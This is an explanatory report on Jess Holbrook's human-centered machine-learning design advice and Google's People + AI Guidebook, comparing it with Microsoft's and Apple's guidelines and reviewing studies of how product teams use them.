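# Reception and influence of Jess Holbrook's human-centered AI design guidance

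## What Holbrook and his colleagues advised, 2017 to 2019

Jess Holbrook is a researcher in user experience (UX), the research and design work that shapes how people use a product. At Google between 2017 and 2019, he helped write two pieces of advice for teams that build products with machine learning, which is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One was a short article with the designer Josh Lovejoy, and the other was the *People + AI Guidebook*, a much longer handbook written by a large group. Machine learning is less predictable than a "Cancel" button, which does the same thing every time. For example, a program that guesses which photos show a particular friend will sometimes be wrong even when nothing has broken. Both pieces are about what designers should do differently when a product relies on such guesses.

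Holbrook trained as a psychologist. In Awkward Silences' *UX Lessons from a Decade Researching AI with Jess Holbrook of Microsoft*, he recalls joining a Google AI team in about 2014, made up of its leader, ten engineers and him. By 2017 he was a UX manager in Google's Research and Machine Intelligence group and co-led People + AI Research (PAIR), according to Google Design's *Design Is [Smart]*. In *PAIR*, Google research scientists Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) had announced that group in July to study how people interact with AI systems. Holbrook later led research teams at Meta, and by March 2026 he headed UX research at Microsoft AI, according to the University of Washington's *UX Speaker Series*.

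### The seven steps of the 2017 article

Lovejoy and Holbrook named their 2017 article *Human-Centered Machine Learning* after a Google UX effort to start machine-learning products from human needs. The article has seven steps, two of which come before a team builds anything. The team should first find the human need, because a model will not find one for them, and then ask whether machine learning adds anything unique.

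Holbrook mocked the usual order of work in a talk at a PAIR conference in September 2017. In Joho the Blog's live-blog *Jess Holbrook*, which is mostly paraphrase, he describes a team that has a data set, looks for a problem to fit it, trains a model and launches "The world's first smart X. Next step: profit." He proposed starting with a problem, such as diagnosing plant diseases, and then looking for tagged photos of plants. When a team asks whether machine learning adds anything, the answer will quite often be no. Google PAIR later listed cases where a plain rule probably beats a model, including a "Home" button that people need to find in the same place, a credit card form, and any task that people explicitly say they want to keep doing themselves.

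Lovejoy and Holbrook also advised teams to fake the model before training it. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person plays the part of the system while a participant uses what looks like a working product. Lovejoy gave his reasons in Google Design's *The UX of AI*, his account of three years of work on Google Clips, a small camera that chose automatically which moments to record. Real models take very long to build and are costly to get wrong. His team had also tested early designs with pictures to which the participants had no real connection. He concluded that, if a team has to choose, a mock-up filled with the user's own content is far more useful than a test with a real model.

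The Clips story also illustrates the advice on labels. A label gives the model the right answer for a training example, and the article advises choosing labels with people who know the subject. To work out what makes a moment memorable, Lovejoy hired a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine arts photographer. At first they discussed dramatic lighting and the rule of thirds, but the software lacked the common sense these ideas depend on. The team went back to simple, consistent examples, many of them showing things to ignore, such as a finger over the lens or the inside of a pocket. The account covers one product, comes from its own designer and gives no figures on whether buyers liked the results, but it is more useful than the rule alone in explaining why labelling is design work.

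Another step is to plan for how users and the model will adapt to each other. When someone deletes suggestions, that changes what the system suggests next, and the new suggestions change the person's mental model, which is their idea of how the system works and what it will do. The Clips team deliberately showed people more clips than it thought were good. By deleting the bad ones, users got a better sense of what the camera was designed to capture.

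The article advises involving engineers early, while the design is still open. Google PAIR later gave a concrete reason for mixed teams. Every model has a reward function, the formula that determines which predictions count as right or wrong. Because this formula drives much of what users experience, UX, product and engineering people should design it together. One question for them to discuss is what would happen to users, their families and wider society if the system optimized the formula perfectly. Perfect search results would be fine, but a system that perfectly held people's attention all day might not be.

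### What an error costs

The remaining step is to weigh the two kinds of error. The article's example is a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) that labels each account "human" or "troll". Calling a person a troll is a false positive, and letting a troll pass as a person is a false negative. Each counts as one mistake in the model's statistics, but only the false positive insults a person.

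In a hypothetical example, a site has 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to trolls. The model gives every account a score, and the site flags accounts that score above a threshold the team chooses. The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Trolls among them | 45 | 29 |
| People wrongly flagged | 15 | 1 |
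| Trolls missed | 5 | 21 |
| Precision | 45/60 = 75% | 29/30 ≈ 97% |
| Recall | 45/50 = 90% | 29/50 = 58% |
| Total errors | 20 | 22 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that get flagged. The strict threshold has higher precision than the loose one but much lower recall. The two make nearly the same number of total errors, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would slightly favor the loose threshold (98.0%) over the strict one (97.8%).

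That would often be the wrong choice. Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one prevents 14 wrongful flags but misses 16 more trolls. The strict threshold is better if a wrongful flag does more than 16/14, or about 1.14, times the harm of a missed troll, which is very likely if a flag means a public ban. If a flag only sends the account to a moderator, who clears it in a minute without the owner ever knowing, the loose threshold looks better. Deciding between them takes ordinary UX research into what happens to the people on either side of the threshold, which the model doesn't measure.

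For other products, recall matters most. Google PAIR gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm is a nuisance but a missed fire is far more dangerous. A listener can skip a bad song recommendation with one tap. PAIR warns against weighting false positives and false negatives equally by default and recommends testing the balance with users.

### The Guidebook of May 2019

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) came out on May 8, during Google's annual developer conference and within months of similar guidelines from Microsoft and Apple. Its intended readers were UX professionals and product managers. More than 100 Google employees collaborated on it, according to Google Design's *I/O 2019* (2019), and Holbrook and his colleague Kristie Fisher presented it on stage the day it came out. In GCP Podcast's *Human-Centered AI with Di Dang*, Dang, a design advocate at Google, discusses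 her part in designing and building it. Google Design's *AI and Design*, a round-table interview, reasonably calls Holbrook "one of the creators".

In that interview Holbrook called the Guidebook "tactical" and said a designer who read it in the morning should be working differently by the afternoon. He saw plenty of high-level talk about the ethics and business of AI, and a growing set of tools, but little connecting the talk to the tools. He also called the Guidebook "version 1.0".

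The *People + AI Guidebook* has six chapters in the order of product development, each with a worksheet. Most of the chapters develop an idea from the 2017 article. Google PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* (2019) summarizes all six.

| Chapter | What the team has to decide | Related steps from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| User Needs + Defining Success | Whether the problem calls for AI, and what counts as success | Need first, unique value, hidden operator, cost of errors, engineers early |
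| Data Collection + Evaluation | Which examples to train on, and how to get good labels | Labels with domain experts |
| Mental Models | How to introduce the system and prepare users for change | Mutual adaptation |
| Explainability + Trust | What to explain, and whether to show the model's confidence | None directly |
| Feedback + Control | What feedback to ask for, and how much users control | Mutual adaptation |
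| Errors + Graceful Failure | How users carry on after a mistake | Cost of errors, in part |

The advice is most practical in the exercises, because many of them are sentences with blanks to fill in. In one, the team names a measure of success, a threshold and the action it will take if the measure crosses that threshold. Google PAIR fills it in for RUN, an imaginary running app it uses as an example throughout. If users reject more than 20% of the suggested playlists and routes, the team should check its model. Google PAIR's *Mental Models* has a template for the first message that a new user sees. It lists the product's benefits, followed by the phrase "Right now, it's not able to", which the team has to finish. The team therefore puts a limitation in writing before launch. The same chapter warns against promising users "AI magic".

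### Calibrated trust

The 2017 article has no step devoted to trust, but the Guidebook's chapter on the subject matters most for the later arguments about the Guidebook. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* starts from the premise that AI products run on statistics and probability, so users should not trust them completely. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability for the task at hand justifies. Some people are suspicious of software whatever its record, which researchers call algorithm aversion, while others rely on a system for things it cannot do.

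Explanations are the first way to correct both too much trust in a system and too little. If users know what data a system uses, they can notice when they have information it lacks. PAIR's example is a navigation app that suddenly alerts a user to leave in five minutes for an appointment. A user who has forgotten giving the app access to a calendar may become suspicious of it, or may assume that it has their whole schedule. The alert can address both mistakes by naming the calendar as its source and including a way to disconnect it. How much users need to know also depends on the stakes. Daily commuters don't need to know how the app estimates arrival times, but a user heading for the airport should be told that the traffic data refresh only once an hour.

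The fullest example is an app that identifies plants from photographs. Suppose it identifies a leaf as poison oak. It can explain in general that it uses color, leaf shape and other factors. It can also explain this particular result by naming the features that point to poison oak, or by saying why the leaf is not a maple (it lacks five points). Explaining the particular result gives the user something to check on the plant itself. The app can also show similar pictures of poison oak next to pictures of other leaves for the user to compare. A user who suspects that the leaf's color caused a mistake can change the lighting and see whether the answer changes.

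All of these are partial explanations, which leave out whatever is unknown, too complex or unhelpful to the user. PAIR thinks a partial explanation is usually the best one available, since even a system's developers may not know precisely how it works.

The second means is to show how confident the model is, and PAIR describes four ways of doing it:

- **A number**, such as "Poison oak (80%)". PAIR calls this risky, because novices may not know whether 80% is high or low for the purpose. For someone about to pick up a leaf that the app calls "maple (80%)", a one-in-five chance of something else is a lot.
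- **A category**, such as high, medium or low. The team has to choose the cut-off points and make clear what the user should do in each case.
- **A ranked list** of likely answers: poison oak, then maple, then blackberry. This suits cases of low confidence, since several candidates send users back to their own judgement.
- **A graphic**, such as error bars on a financial forecast. Experts in a field often read these best.

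A team can also show no figure at all, since few people would act differently on 85.8% than on 87%, and a misleadingly high figure may lead users to accept a result blindly. Holbrook raised a broader version of this idea in the round table. He admired the old label maker, whose white letters are places where the plastic has failed under pressure, and wondered how designers might show the limits of AI so that people better understand what it can do.

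This mechanism is plausible, but the chapter contains little evidence that it works. PAIR says only that users who are told a prediction could be wrong may trust that prediction less but rely on the product more in the long run, and it cites no study for this. Displaying "80%" helps only if the app is right about four times in five when it shows that figure, and the chapter includes no step for checking this. The user research it proposes consists of questions such as how trusting people feel about a recommendation, on a scale. The answers measure how much people trust the app, but to learn whether that trust is calibrated, a team would have to compare how often people accept the app's right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones.

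PAIR saw limits to partial explanation. A phone camera that adjusts to the light needs no explanation, but for software that a government uses in sentencing criminals, PAIR expects disclosure complete enough for a third party to replicate the results: "Nothing less than total accountability would be sufficient for a fair, contestable decision." Accountability means that an identifiable party has to answer for a system's effects and face consequences for them. Disclosure helps with that, but it doesn't establish who that party is or what the consequences are, and the chapter gives no advice on how to arrange either.

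David Weinberger, PAIR's writer-in-residence, went a little further in an essay for the Google PAIR symposium later in 2019. He wrote that if self-driving cars cut American traffic deaths by 90%, they would still kill 3,600 people a year. He added that such a system may need a way to provide redress to people harmed by its errors, even when the errors stay within the predicted range.

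## Google, Microsoft and Apple guidelines compared, 2019 to 2020

Microsoft researchers were using Lovejoy and Holbrook's article months before Google published the Guidebook. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) cite it among the public articles from which they gathered candidate guidelines, and they list its retrieval date as September 2018. They presented their guidelines at a conference in Glasgow that ran from May 4 to 9, 2019, the same week Google published its own.

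The paper cites the article as one source among many. The team also collected guidelines from inside Microsoft and from other companies, checked them against customers' complaints and bug reports, and reviewed two decades of research papers. The paper gives four public articles as examples, including the 2017 article and Lovejoy's account of Google Clips. But it doesn't trace any guideline back to the 2017 article. It explicitly credits only Eric Horvitz, a co-author, whose 1999 principles for software that shares control with its user match eight of Microsoft's 18 guidelines. Some of the shared ideas are older still, such as Donald Norman's 1994 advice that designers manage what people expect of software agents. A Microsoft guideline that resembles one of Lovejoy and Holbrook's steps may therefore have come from another source.

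### From 168 candidates to 18 guidelines

The search found 168 candidate guidelines, which three members of the team grouped into 35 concepts. The team then cut these to 20 by removing concepts that suited only one sort of product ("establish that the bot is not human"), applied to any software ("display output effectively"), or were too vague to design for directly ("build trust").

The Guidebook has much to do with trust, but Amershi and colleagues dropped it from their guidelines because they wanted rules that an evaluator could check by looking at an interface. An evaluator can see whether a music app explains why it picked a song, but not whether listeners trust the app, or trust it as much as it deserves. So the team kept observable guidelines that it thought likely to contribute to trust, such as telling users how often the system may make mistakes. This is a sensible way to get a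 usable checklist, but the link between the checklist and trust remains an assumption because none of the team's later tests measured how much anyone trusted a product.

Eleven team members then tried the 20 guidelines on 13 AI products and features, including email filters, a navigation system and a news feed. They adapted heuristic evaluation, a usability check in which evaluators look for faults in an interface by inspecting it against a list of rules. The evaluators spent an hour looking for places where a product followed or broke each guideline, in order to test the guidelines rather than the product.

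As a result of the exercise, the team folded "fallback to a human where appropriate" into a broader guideline about doing less when the system is unsure what the user wants. It dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody could find an example of it. It also split a guideline on invoking, correcting and dismissing the system into three, since a product might pass one part of the combined rule and fail another. The revised list had 18 guidelines, each a short instruction starting with a verb.

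### What the 49 practitioners found

For the main test, the team recruited 49 people with at least a year's experience in designing or studying interfaces. It chose 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as online shops and step counters. Only two of the products were Microsoft's. Each participant took one feature of a product they knew, such as a shop's recommendations, and looked for examples of every guideline.

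After cleaning the data, Amershi and colleagues had 785 examples. Participants reported 313 applications of a guideline and 277 violations, rated 89 cases as neutral, and judged that the guideline did not apply in the other 106. Only 14% of the examples were rated "does not apply", which is decent evidence that the guidelines are relevant to ordinary consumer products. But the products broke the guidelines nearly as often as they followed them. "Make clear why the system did what it did" was among the most violated guidelines, even though researchers had been working on explanations for years. Google PAIR's trust chapter is mostly about the same problem.

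There are reasons to discount the 14% a little. The team recruited through mailing lists at one large software company, evidently Microsoft. They note that 11 of the 49 participants were interns from various universities, and argue that a company's values are unlikely to affect how clear someone finds a sentence. That seems right about clarity, but the payment is more of a concern. Participants earned between $50 and $70, depending on how many applications or violations they illustrated with screenshots, so they had a small incentive to find that a guideline applied. The researchers also removed 73 "does not apply" answers from people who seemed to mean only that they couldn't find an example. Removing them was reasonable, but keeping them would have raised the share to about 21%.

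Amershi and colleagues also slightly overstate the coverage. They write that participants found every guideline applied or violated in every product category, but they report no instances of "Scope services when in doubt" in social networks and none of "Update and adapt cautiously" in activity trackers. Some participants explained that they couldn't judge these guidelines in a single session. It is hard to tell after an hour's use whether a system changes too abruptly.

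The study's larger limitation is that it tested only the guidelines' relevance and clarity. Nobody redesigned a product to follow them and checked whether people used it more successfully than the original.

In the last step, 11 experts from the same company compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines that the team had rewritten after the main test. They preferred the new version of eight. Five of the experts still had trouble telling apart the first two guidelines, which ask designers to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. The distinction matters for calibrated trust. For example, a plant app might truthfully advertise that it recognizes 5,000 species and still misidentify a third of the leaves people show it.

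### Apple's inputs and outputs

Apple followed at its developer conference in June 2019 with a machine-learning section in its design guidelines for app developers. Apple sorts the advice into inputs and outputs. Inputs are the ways an app learns from people, including explicit feedback, such as a tap on "dislike", and implicit feedback, such as which songs someone plays to the end. Outputs are what the app shows, including how it deals with mistakes, confidence and its limitations.

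One of the inputs in Apple's guidelines is "calibration", which means collecting information from a person that a feature needs before it can work for them. This is unrelated to calibrated trust. Apple advises app makers to keep calibration quick, ask for it only once and let people cancel at any time.

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* that Apple gave no references or data for its guidelines. They took the guidelines to be a record of design principles already in use inside the company. Outsiders can't check such a record the way they can check Microsoft's study. Still, good designers may know things they have never tested, and Apple's advice is better than Google's on one subject.

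Apple shares Google's doubts about showing users bare confidence numbers. Its example is a music app that puts "97% match" next to a new song, which doesn't give the listener enough information to make a choice. WWDC Notes' *Designing Great ML Experiences*, a community summary of Apple's 2019 conference talk, gives a similar example of an app that should show a range of arrival times instead of an 85% chance of getting home at 6pm. But Apple also tells designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, a step that Google PAIR's trust chapter doesn't include. Apple recommends hiding low-confidence results when the team knows that the values correspond to result quality.

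### One wrong recommendation, three sets of advice

Two complaints from Microsoft's study make a good test case. A participant who had already bought tennis balls on a shopping site kept seeing them while looking for paper towels. After viewing many tennis balls, a participant on the same site clicked on one camera, and all the recommendations switched to electronics.

Most of Microsoft's advice concerns what happens after the bad suggestion appears. The shopper should be able to ignore or dismiss it, correct it, find out why it appeared, give feedback on it and see what effect that feedback will have. "Update and adapt cautiously" applies to the camera, since one stray click should not replace a whole list.

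The site did badly on correction because a participant found no way to remove items already bought. Participants disagreed on explanation. One found a "Why recommended" link and counted it as a clear success, while another wrote of the same site, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Both were probably describing the site accurately, since an explanation behind a link helps only the people who notice the link. A single evaluator can easily miss this difference, which is a good reason to use several, as the study did.

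Apple's guidelines cover many of the same topics. Apple calls a short explanation an attribution and gives the example of a book app that suggests thrillers with the line "Because you've read mysteries". It is more specific than Microsoft about how an app should learn from the shopper. In the list Wright and colleagues compiled, Apple advises acting on explicit feedback immediately and permanently. With implicit feedback, it warns against narrowing what people get to explore. So if the shopper taps "not interested" on the tennis balls, the tennis balls should disappear for good, but the accidental click on a camera should count for much less. Apple also tells teams never to rely on corrections, such as a dismiss button, to make up for poor results.

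Apple's and Microsoft's advice on feedback can conflict. Apple says not to ask for both positive and negative feedback. A participant in Microsoft's study gave a music app's love and dislike buttons as a good example of "Encourage granular feedback", and Amershi and colleagues published it as one. A designer using both documents would have to choose between them, and neither company compares the two designs.

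Google's guidelines, in the same compilation, start with the cause of the mistake and separate mislabeled results from "context errors". The tennis balls look like a context error, because the site recommended a product for the right sport at the wrong time. A team could then check whether the recommender receives purchase records or only viewing history. It could also check the reward function. If that function counts every click as a success, the site may keep showing tennis balls to someone who clicks on them out of habit and never needs more, a problem that changing the dismiss button would not fix.

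Google also has advice for the interface, such as giving users a way forward after a failure and telling them when their feedback will take effect. But a reviewer who has an hour to assess a finished product would find Microsoft's list more useful, because it is short enough to go through line by line. Google's advice is more useful to a team that can still change the data.

### What the counts can and cannot support

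Wright and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and the University of Konstanz, tried to measure such differences. They broke the three documents into individual guidelines, sorted them into twelve categories and calculated the share of each company's guidelines in each category. The table shows their totals, with counts for two subjects from the full list in their appendix.

| | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
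|---|---|---|---|
| All guidelines | 113 | 18 | 59 |
| On training and training data | 30 (27%) | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| On expectations and mental models | 11 (10%) | 7 (39%) | 6 (10%) |
| Weight of a single guideline | 0.9% | 5.6% | 1.7% |

On training, only Google gave much weight to where data come from, who labels them and how to balance precision against recall. Wright and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects an engineering-driven effort at Google, a more academic one at Microsoft and a culture of smooth user experience at Apple. A simpler explanation for Microsoft's lack of training guidelines is that Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out advice on building a model, because evaluators can't see it in an interface. They say that some of this advice is important, and they wanted future work on how designers and model developers could apply it together.

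The other striking result, that nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concern mental models, is much weaker. It rests on seven guidelines, and a single guideline makes up 5.6% of Microsoft's set but only 0.9% of Google's. Wright and colleagues put "Make clear why the system did what it did" under mental models, although they had a separate category for explainability. They also put "Scope services when in doubt" there, although Amershi and colleagues had grouped it with advice for when the system is wrong. Moving those two guidelines to other categories would cut Microsoft's share from 39% to 28%, while moving two of Google's would change its share by less than two points. Google also has more guidelines on mental models than Microsoft does in absolute numbers.

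The items counted as guidelines also differ in scope. Microsoft's team wrote each guideline as one complete instruction, while Google's 113 include "Numeric" and "Categorical", which are two of the ways to display confidence and not really guidelines. A long handbook with many subheadings tends to produce a high count.

The counts are also inconsistent. The three totals add up to 190, but Wright and colleagues say they sorted 194 guidelines after excluding some. Their appendix lists 189. It omits one Microsoft guideline, "Support efficient invocation", and credits another, "Update and adapt cautiously", to Apple. These discrepancies are too small to affect a gap of 30 to 1 to 0, but differences of a few percentage points are not worth interpreting.

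### The guidelines since then

The three documents are still the usual points of reference. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) covers Microsoft, Google and Apple in its review of leading companies' recommendations, alongside standards from international and national bodies.

Microsoft built the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit around its guidelines and released it in July 2021 (Ehrlich, 2021, *Microsoft Releases Toolkit on Designing AI for Humans*). Its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page still presents the same 18 guidelines, now with a library of examples and design patterns for each. Microsoft calls them "evidence-based best practices". That description is fair if it refers to evidence that the guidelines are relevant and clear, but the 2019 study gives no evidence that products improve when teams follow them.

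Microsoft also added a planning spreadsheet, the *HAX Workbook*. A team selects the guidelines that matter for its product and works out what each would require from the interface, the model, the data and the engineering. It then estimates the work as small, medium or large, weighs that work against the benefit to users, and tracks progress. Microsoft made the workbook after product teams told it that many of the guidelines depended on engineering more than design. For example, an app can show a shopper why it recommended tennis balls only if engineers built the recommender to record the reasons for its recommendations. Although Microsoft chose guidelines that people could check on the screen, it came to advise teams to involve engineers early, much as Lovejoy and Holbrook had in 2017.

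Apple has changed more, and its *Human Interface Guidelines* now have separate pages for machine learning and for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or images. The generative AI page first appeared on June 9, 2025, according to the change log in Apple's *What's new* (2026). In an Apple talk for developers that year, a researcher in human-centered AI and an AI safety engineer presented the company's advice on generative features together and spent more than seven minutes on safety.

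On June 8, 2026, Apple added guidance to its generative AI page on letting people refine results and on giving them feedback while the system is still generating. It also revised its advice on choosing a type of model, and made only minor edits for clarity to the machine-learning page. The guidance on refining results is close to Apple's earlier *Corrections* guidance, which uses the example of a photo app that crops a picture badly, which a person can fix by moving the edges of the crop. A generated paragraph is harder to fix because the person first has to notice which sentence is wrong.

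## How product teams and researchers used the Guidebook, 2020 to 2026

Most of the early accounts of teams using the Guidebook came from Google. In a 2020 conference talk, *Designing Human-Centered AI Products*, Dang and Fisher described a Google product team that had used it to design a new AI feature. Google PAIR's *Case Studies* page has five more accounts, four about Google products (Photos, Flights, the children's reading app Read Along and the comment-moderation tool Tune) and one about BenchSci, a biomedical research tool.

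PAIR describes this work as "done with or in the spirit of the Guidebook", so it is unclear which teams used it. The teams tell their own stories and PAIR chooses which to publish, so a project that followed the advice and failed is unlikely to appear. The page is a fair record of what Google considers good practice, but it doesn't show that the Guidebook improved anything.

The best evidence on use comes from *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), for which Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people on 23 product teams in 14 organizations. Sixteen of the interviewees worked at Google. Twenty-eight of the 31 were UX designers, UX researchers or design managers, and the other three were product managers. Their products included tools for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and code completion. The interviewers asked each person to go through a recent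 case in which they had used the Guidebook and, where possible, to share the resulting worksheets and slides.

This was close to an in-house study. PAIR ran it with funding from Google Research, where Yildirim was an intern. Two of the authors had helped develop the Guidebook, though neither conducted any interviews. Google's legal department helped review the paper and decide to submit it. The authors thank Holbrook, Dang and Fisher for their support but don't specify what any of them did.

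The paper reports complaints openly, so the Google connection matters less than the choice of participants. Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had already used the Guidebook, and they acknowledge that these people may be unusually keen on guidelines. The interviews can show how such people use it, but not how many designers use it or how many tried it and gave up.

### Teaching, vocabulary and winning arguments

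Participants told Yildirim and colleagues a great deal about teaching, though the researchers had expected to hear mainly about product design. Seven people who had never worked with AI taught themselves from the Guidebook. Others gave talks based on it, one of them to an audience of 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few structured an internal course around its chapters.

Several participants valued the shared vocabulary because colleagues had been using the same word for different things. For example, a designer and an engineer could easily agree to make the troll filter "more accurate" when one wants fewer wrongful flags and the other wants fewer missed trolls. If both know the terms precision and recall, they will notice that they disagree.

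People also used the Guidebook to win arguments. One product manager said that without principles, a discussion comes down to personal opinion, and that a recommendation is stronger when it is tied to a published guideline. All four UX researchers in the study cited the Guidebook as they would a literature review. One had presented interview findings to data scientists, who asked how far the findings generalized. The researcher was glad to have the Guidebook to point to as well as the literature.

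Quoting the Guidebook as evidence is a little worrying. Google PAIR bases its recommendations on the experience of Google staff and outside experts as well as academic research, and its trust chapter cites no study for some important claims. A designer who quotes it is often passing on the opinion of experienced people at Google. That opinion may well be right, but a data scientist can't use it to judge whether a handful of interviews represents the product's users.

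Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own AI design guidelines, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. Some also consulted other companies' guidelines and academic papers. Participants explained that guidance has to fit a team's own field and organization. They also criticized the Guidebook's examples for concentrating on consumer apps. A designer of diagnostic tools found even general medical examples too remote and wanted ones from medical imaging. Another participant said that when a request is unclear, a voice assistant should repeat it back, while a chatbot should offer several options. The Guidebook may have had most influence through these in-house guidelines, but that influence is hard for outsiders to trace, and designers who use the guidelines may never have heard of PAIR.

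Holbrook had called the Guidebook "tactical", and the individual designers and researchers used it that way. Managers treated it more as a strategic resource. Yildirim and colleagues saw no difference between people inside and outside Google.

Participants often believed that the Guidebook had improved their products. Yildirim and colleagues did not try to measure this, and six participants said they had trouble measuring it themselves. The lack of numbers mattered when one UX researcher proposed adding explanations to a product and the team asked whether the explanations belonged in the first release. The designers made their case by mocking up a few versions and testing them with users.

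### Why trust came up most and data least

Participants talked about the chapter on explainability and trust more than any other. One compared defining trust to asking "what is love?", and participants used the word for several different problems. Some users didn't understand what the system could do and ignored its suggestions. Others understood what it was supposed to do but doubted that it would do it. A few participants used "trust" to refer to biased or wrong results.

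These problems need different remedies. A clearer introduction may help users who don't know what a system does, and a visible track record may help those who doubt it. But if the results are wrong, users are right to distrust them, and the team should fix the model. A team that hears "people don't trust it" and responds with a friendlier explanation could lead them to trust wrong results. The measures participants mentioned, such as adoption, satisfaction and engagement, might not reveal the mistake, since they can all rise when people trust a system more than they should.

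Few participants mentioned the chapter on data collection and evaluation. When the interviewers asked about it, most said they worked with pretrained models. Only three of the 20 participants without a lead role had helped collect the initial training data. Most worked instead with the feedback that users give after launch.

So designers made the least use of the part of Google's advice that most distinguishes it from Microsoft's and Apple's. This is a pity, because participants who had helped choose training data seemed more aware of possible bias and harm. Engineers and data scientists may read the chapter, however. Some participants said that those on their teams used the Guidebook, but the researchers could not recruit any.

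Google PAIR's own training materials have a similar balance. The *Workshop Facilitator’s Guide* sets out a two-day workshop for teams that want to apply the Guidebook to a product. On the second day, the team spends 45 minutes on errors, 40 on explanations and 25 on places where users might trust the product too much or too little. The 20-minute session on data is the shortest of the design sessions.

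### The metric that users didn't need

One product manager who worked on search gave the study's clearest example of a badly chosen problem. The company had given a data science team a metric called "time to last result". The team had to predict when all the relevant results would have loaded, so that the system could stop searching. The product team then did user research and found that people cared only about the first three results, not whether more were still loading.

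The product manager said that people had been treating machine learning as a technical solution without asking what problem users had, and that as a result much of what they shipped didn't work. The manager now uses the Guidebook's first chapter, on user needs, to raise that question. Ordinary user research exposed the bad metric, and a team could do that research without a guidebook, but the chapter gives them a reason to do it before the data scientists start work.

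Five other participants recalled failed or canceled projects and wished they had spent longer defining the problem. The worksheets can help with this. A designer on a medical diagnosis product asked colleagues to write down separately who the product was for, how people would use it and what they would gain. The answers differed, and the team had to settle the disagreement.

But the main complaint in the study was that the Guidebook gives too little help with finding the right problem. One UX researcher said it "really focuses on optimizing a design you already have". Google PAIR's workshop fits this description. A team picks up to five "critical moments", such as an error message or a recommendation, where users might gain or lose trust. PAIR notes that these moments are meant to come from an existing product the team wants to improve, though a team can also use hypothetical ones. None of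 the sessions is specifically about whether the product needs AI.

The complaint makes sense even though Lovejoy and Holbrook's 2017 article and the Guidebook both start with finding the human need. Knowing a need doesn't tell a designer whether AI can meet it. The product manager from the search team said that other product managers didn't know how to ask a data scientist whether machine learning could solve a problem. Users can't tell designers where AI would help either. A UX researcher had asked people where they wanted machine intelligence, without success, and concluded that it was better to learn what was painful about their work and then look for places where AI might fit.

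Some teams had made their own lists of what AI can do. One team's list had four headings (discovery, recommendation, prediction and automation) and gave examples of what each could offer customers. On another team, only the machine-learning engineers had known what the technology could do until a UX researcher drew up a list. Designers and product managers could then take one capability at a time and think of features that would use it. Such a list would be a sensible addition to the Guidebook's first chapter.

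The other difficulty is that many designers don't get to start with users' needs. One said that projects often arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so designers rarely got to ask whether to use it. Holbrook had made fun of teams that start with a data set and go looking for a problem. Several participants described a middle approach, starting with both users' needs and the company's existing models and looking for a match. It seems reasonable for a company that already has a good model to ask where it might be useful, and the method goes wrong only if the company won't accept that the model may not be useful anywhere.

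### Designers and engineers

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) explains why designers have trouble following such advice alone. In ordinary software development, designers specify what users will see and do, and engineers build it. Each group can ignore most of the other's work, an arrangement called separation of concerns.

The researchers collected 280 guidelines from Google, Microsoft, Apple and other industry sources. After removing or merging similar ones, they had 249, which they sorted by the part of the system each one concerns.

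| What the guidelines concern | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs and mental models | 89 | 36% |
| The interface | 65 | 26% |
| The AI model | 61 | 24% |
| Training data | 34 | 14% |

A designer can't change the model or the training data alone, and 38% of the guidelines concern one or the other. Microsoft's product teams had pointed out that even an interface guideline may depend on engineering. Subramonyam and colleagues found that the guidelines set goals for designers and engineers but don't advise the two groups on how to work together.

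They then interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organizations, and heard complaints from both sides. One AI team had devised a detailed set of labels for media content and asked a designer to find a place for them in a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, and making them useful took a lot of rework and retraining. An engineer described the opposite problem and called a finely detailed design document "garbage" because it took no account of how the software would work.

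A manager in the study objected to the rule of finding the need first. The manager agreed that a product has to meet a need, but said that companies always have research on new capabilities under way and that it would be absurd to tell everyone to stop until someone finds a need. This is surely true of large companies, but it is a weak reason to launch whatever the research produces.

Lovejoy and Holbrook's advice to involve engineers early is also hard to follow in practice. According to one engineer, designers say they are busy when someone tries to include them early, then complain afterwards that nobody did.

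The teams that coped best shared unfinished work that each side would normally keep to itself. Subramonyam and colleagues call these materials "leaky abstractions". In software, an abstraction hides details that other people don't need, and a leaky one reveals some of them. In one project, a designer wanted a system to recognize ten facial expressions. The engineers built a rough version without the product's interface and found that three of the expressions were too hard to recognize reliably. They told the designer to drop those and offered two others that worked. If the designer had finished the specification first, the team would have discovered the problem much later.

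Another designer wanted to tell users of a food app why it recommended a dish. A data scientist supplied real output from the model and explained the equations and weights behind it, and the designer used this to build a Wizard of Oz prototype. This improves on the hidden-operator test in the 2017 article because users react to explanations that the finished product could give.

Subramonyam and colleagues recommend that teams wait to settle the details of the model and the interface until they have tested early versions of both together. The examples make a good case for this, but the evidence is people's accounts of their own projects. The researchers recruited participants through university alumni and other contacts, and they didn't compare the products of teams that worked this way with those of teams that didn't.

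### A survey of what teams specify

In *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues also used the Guidebook's six chapters as the basis for a survey on requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system has to do. They added advice from Microsoft and Apple, from a planning template for machine learning, and from 12 research papers. They left out interface design and replaced the chapter on mental models with questions about choosing and training a model.

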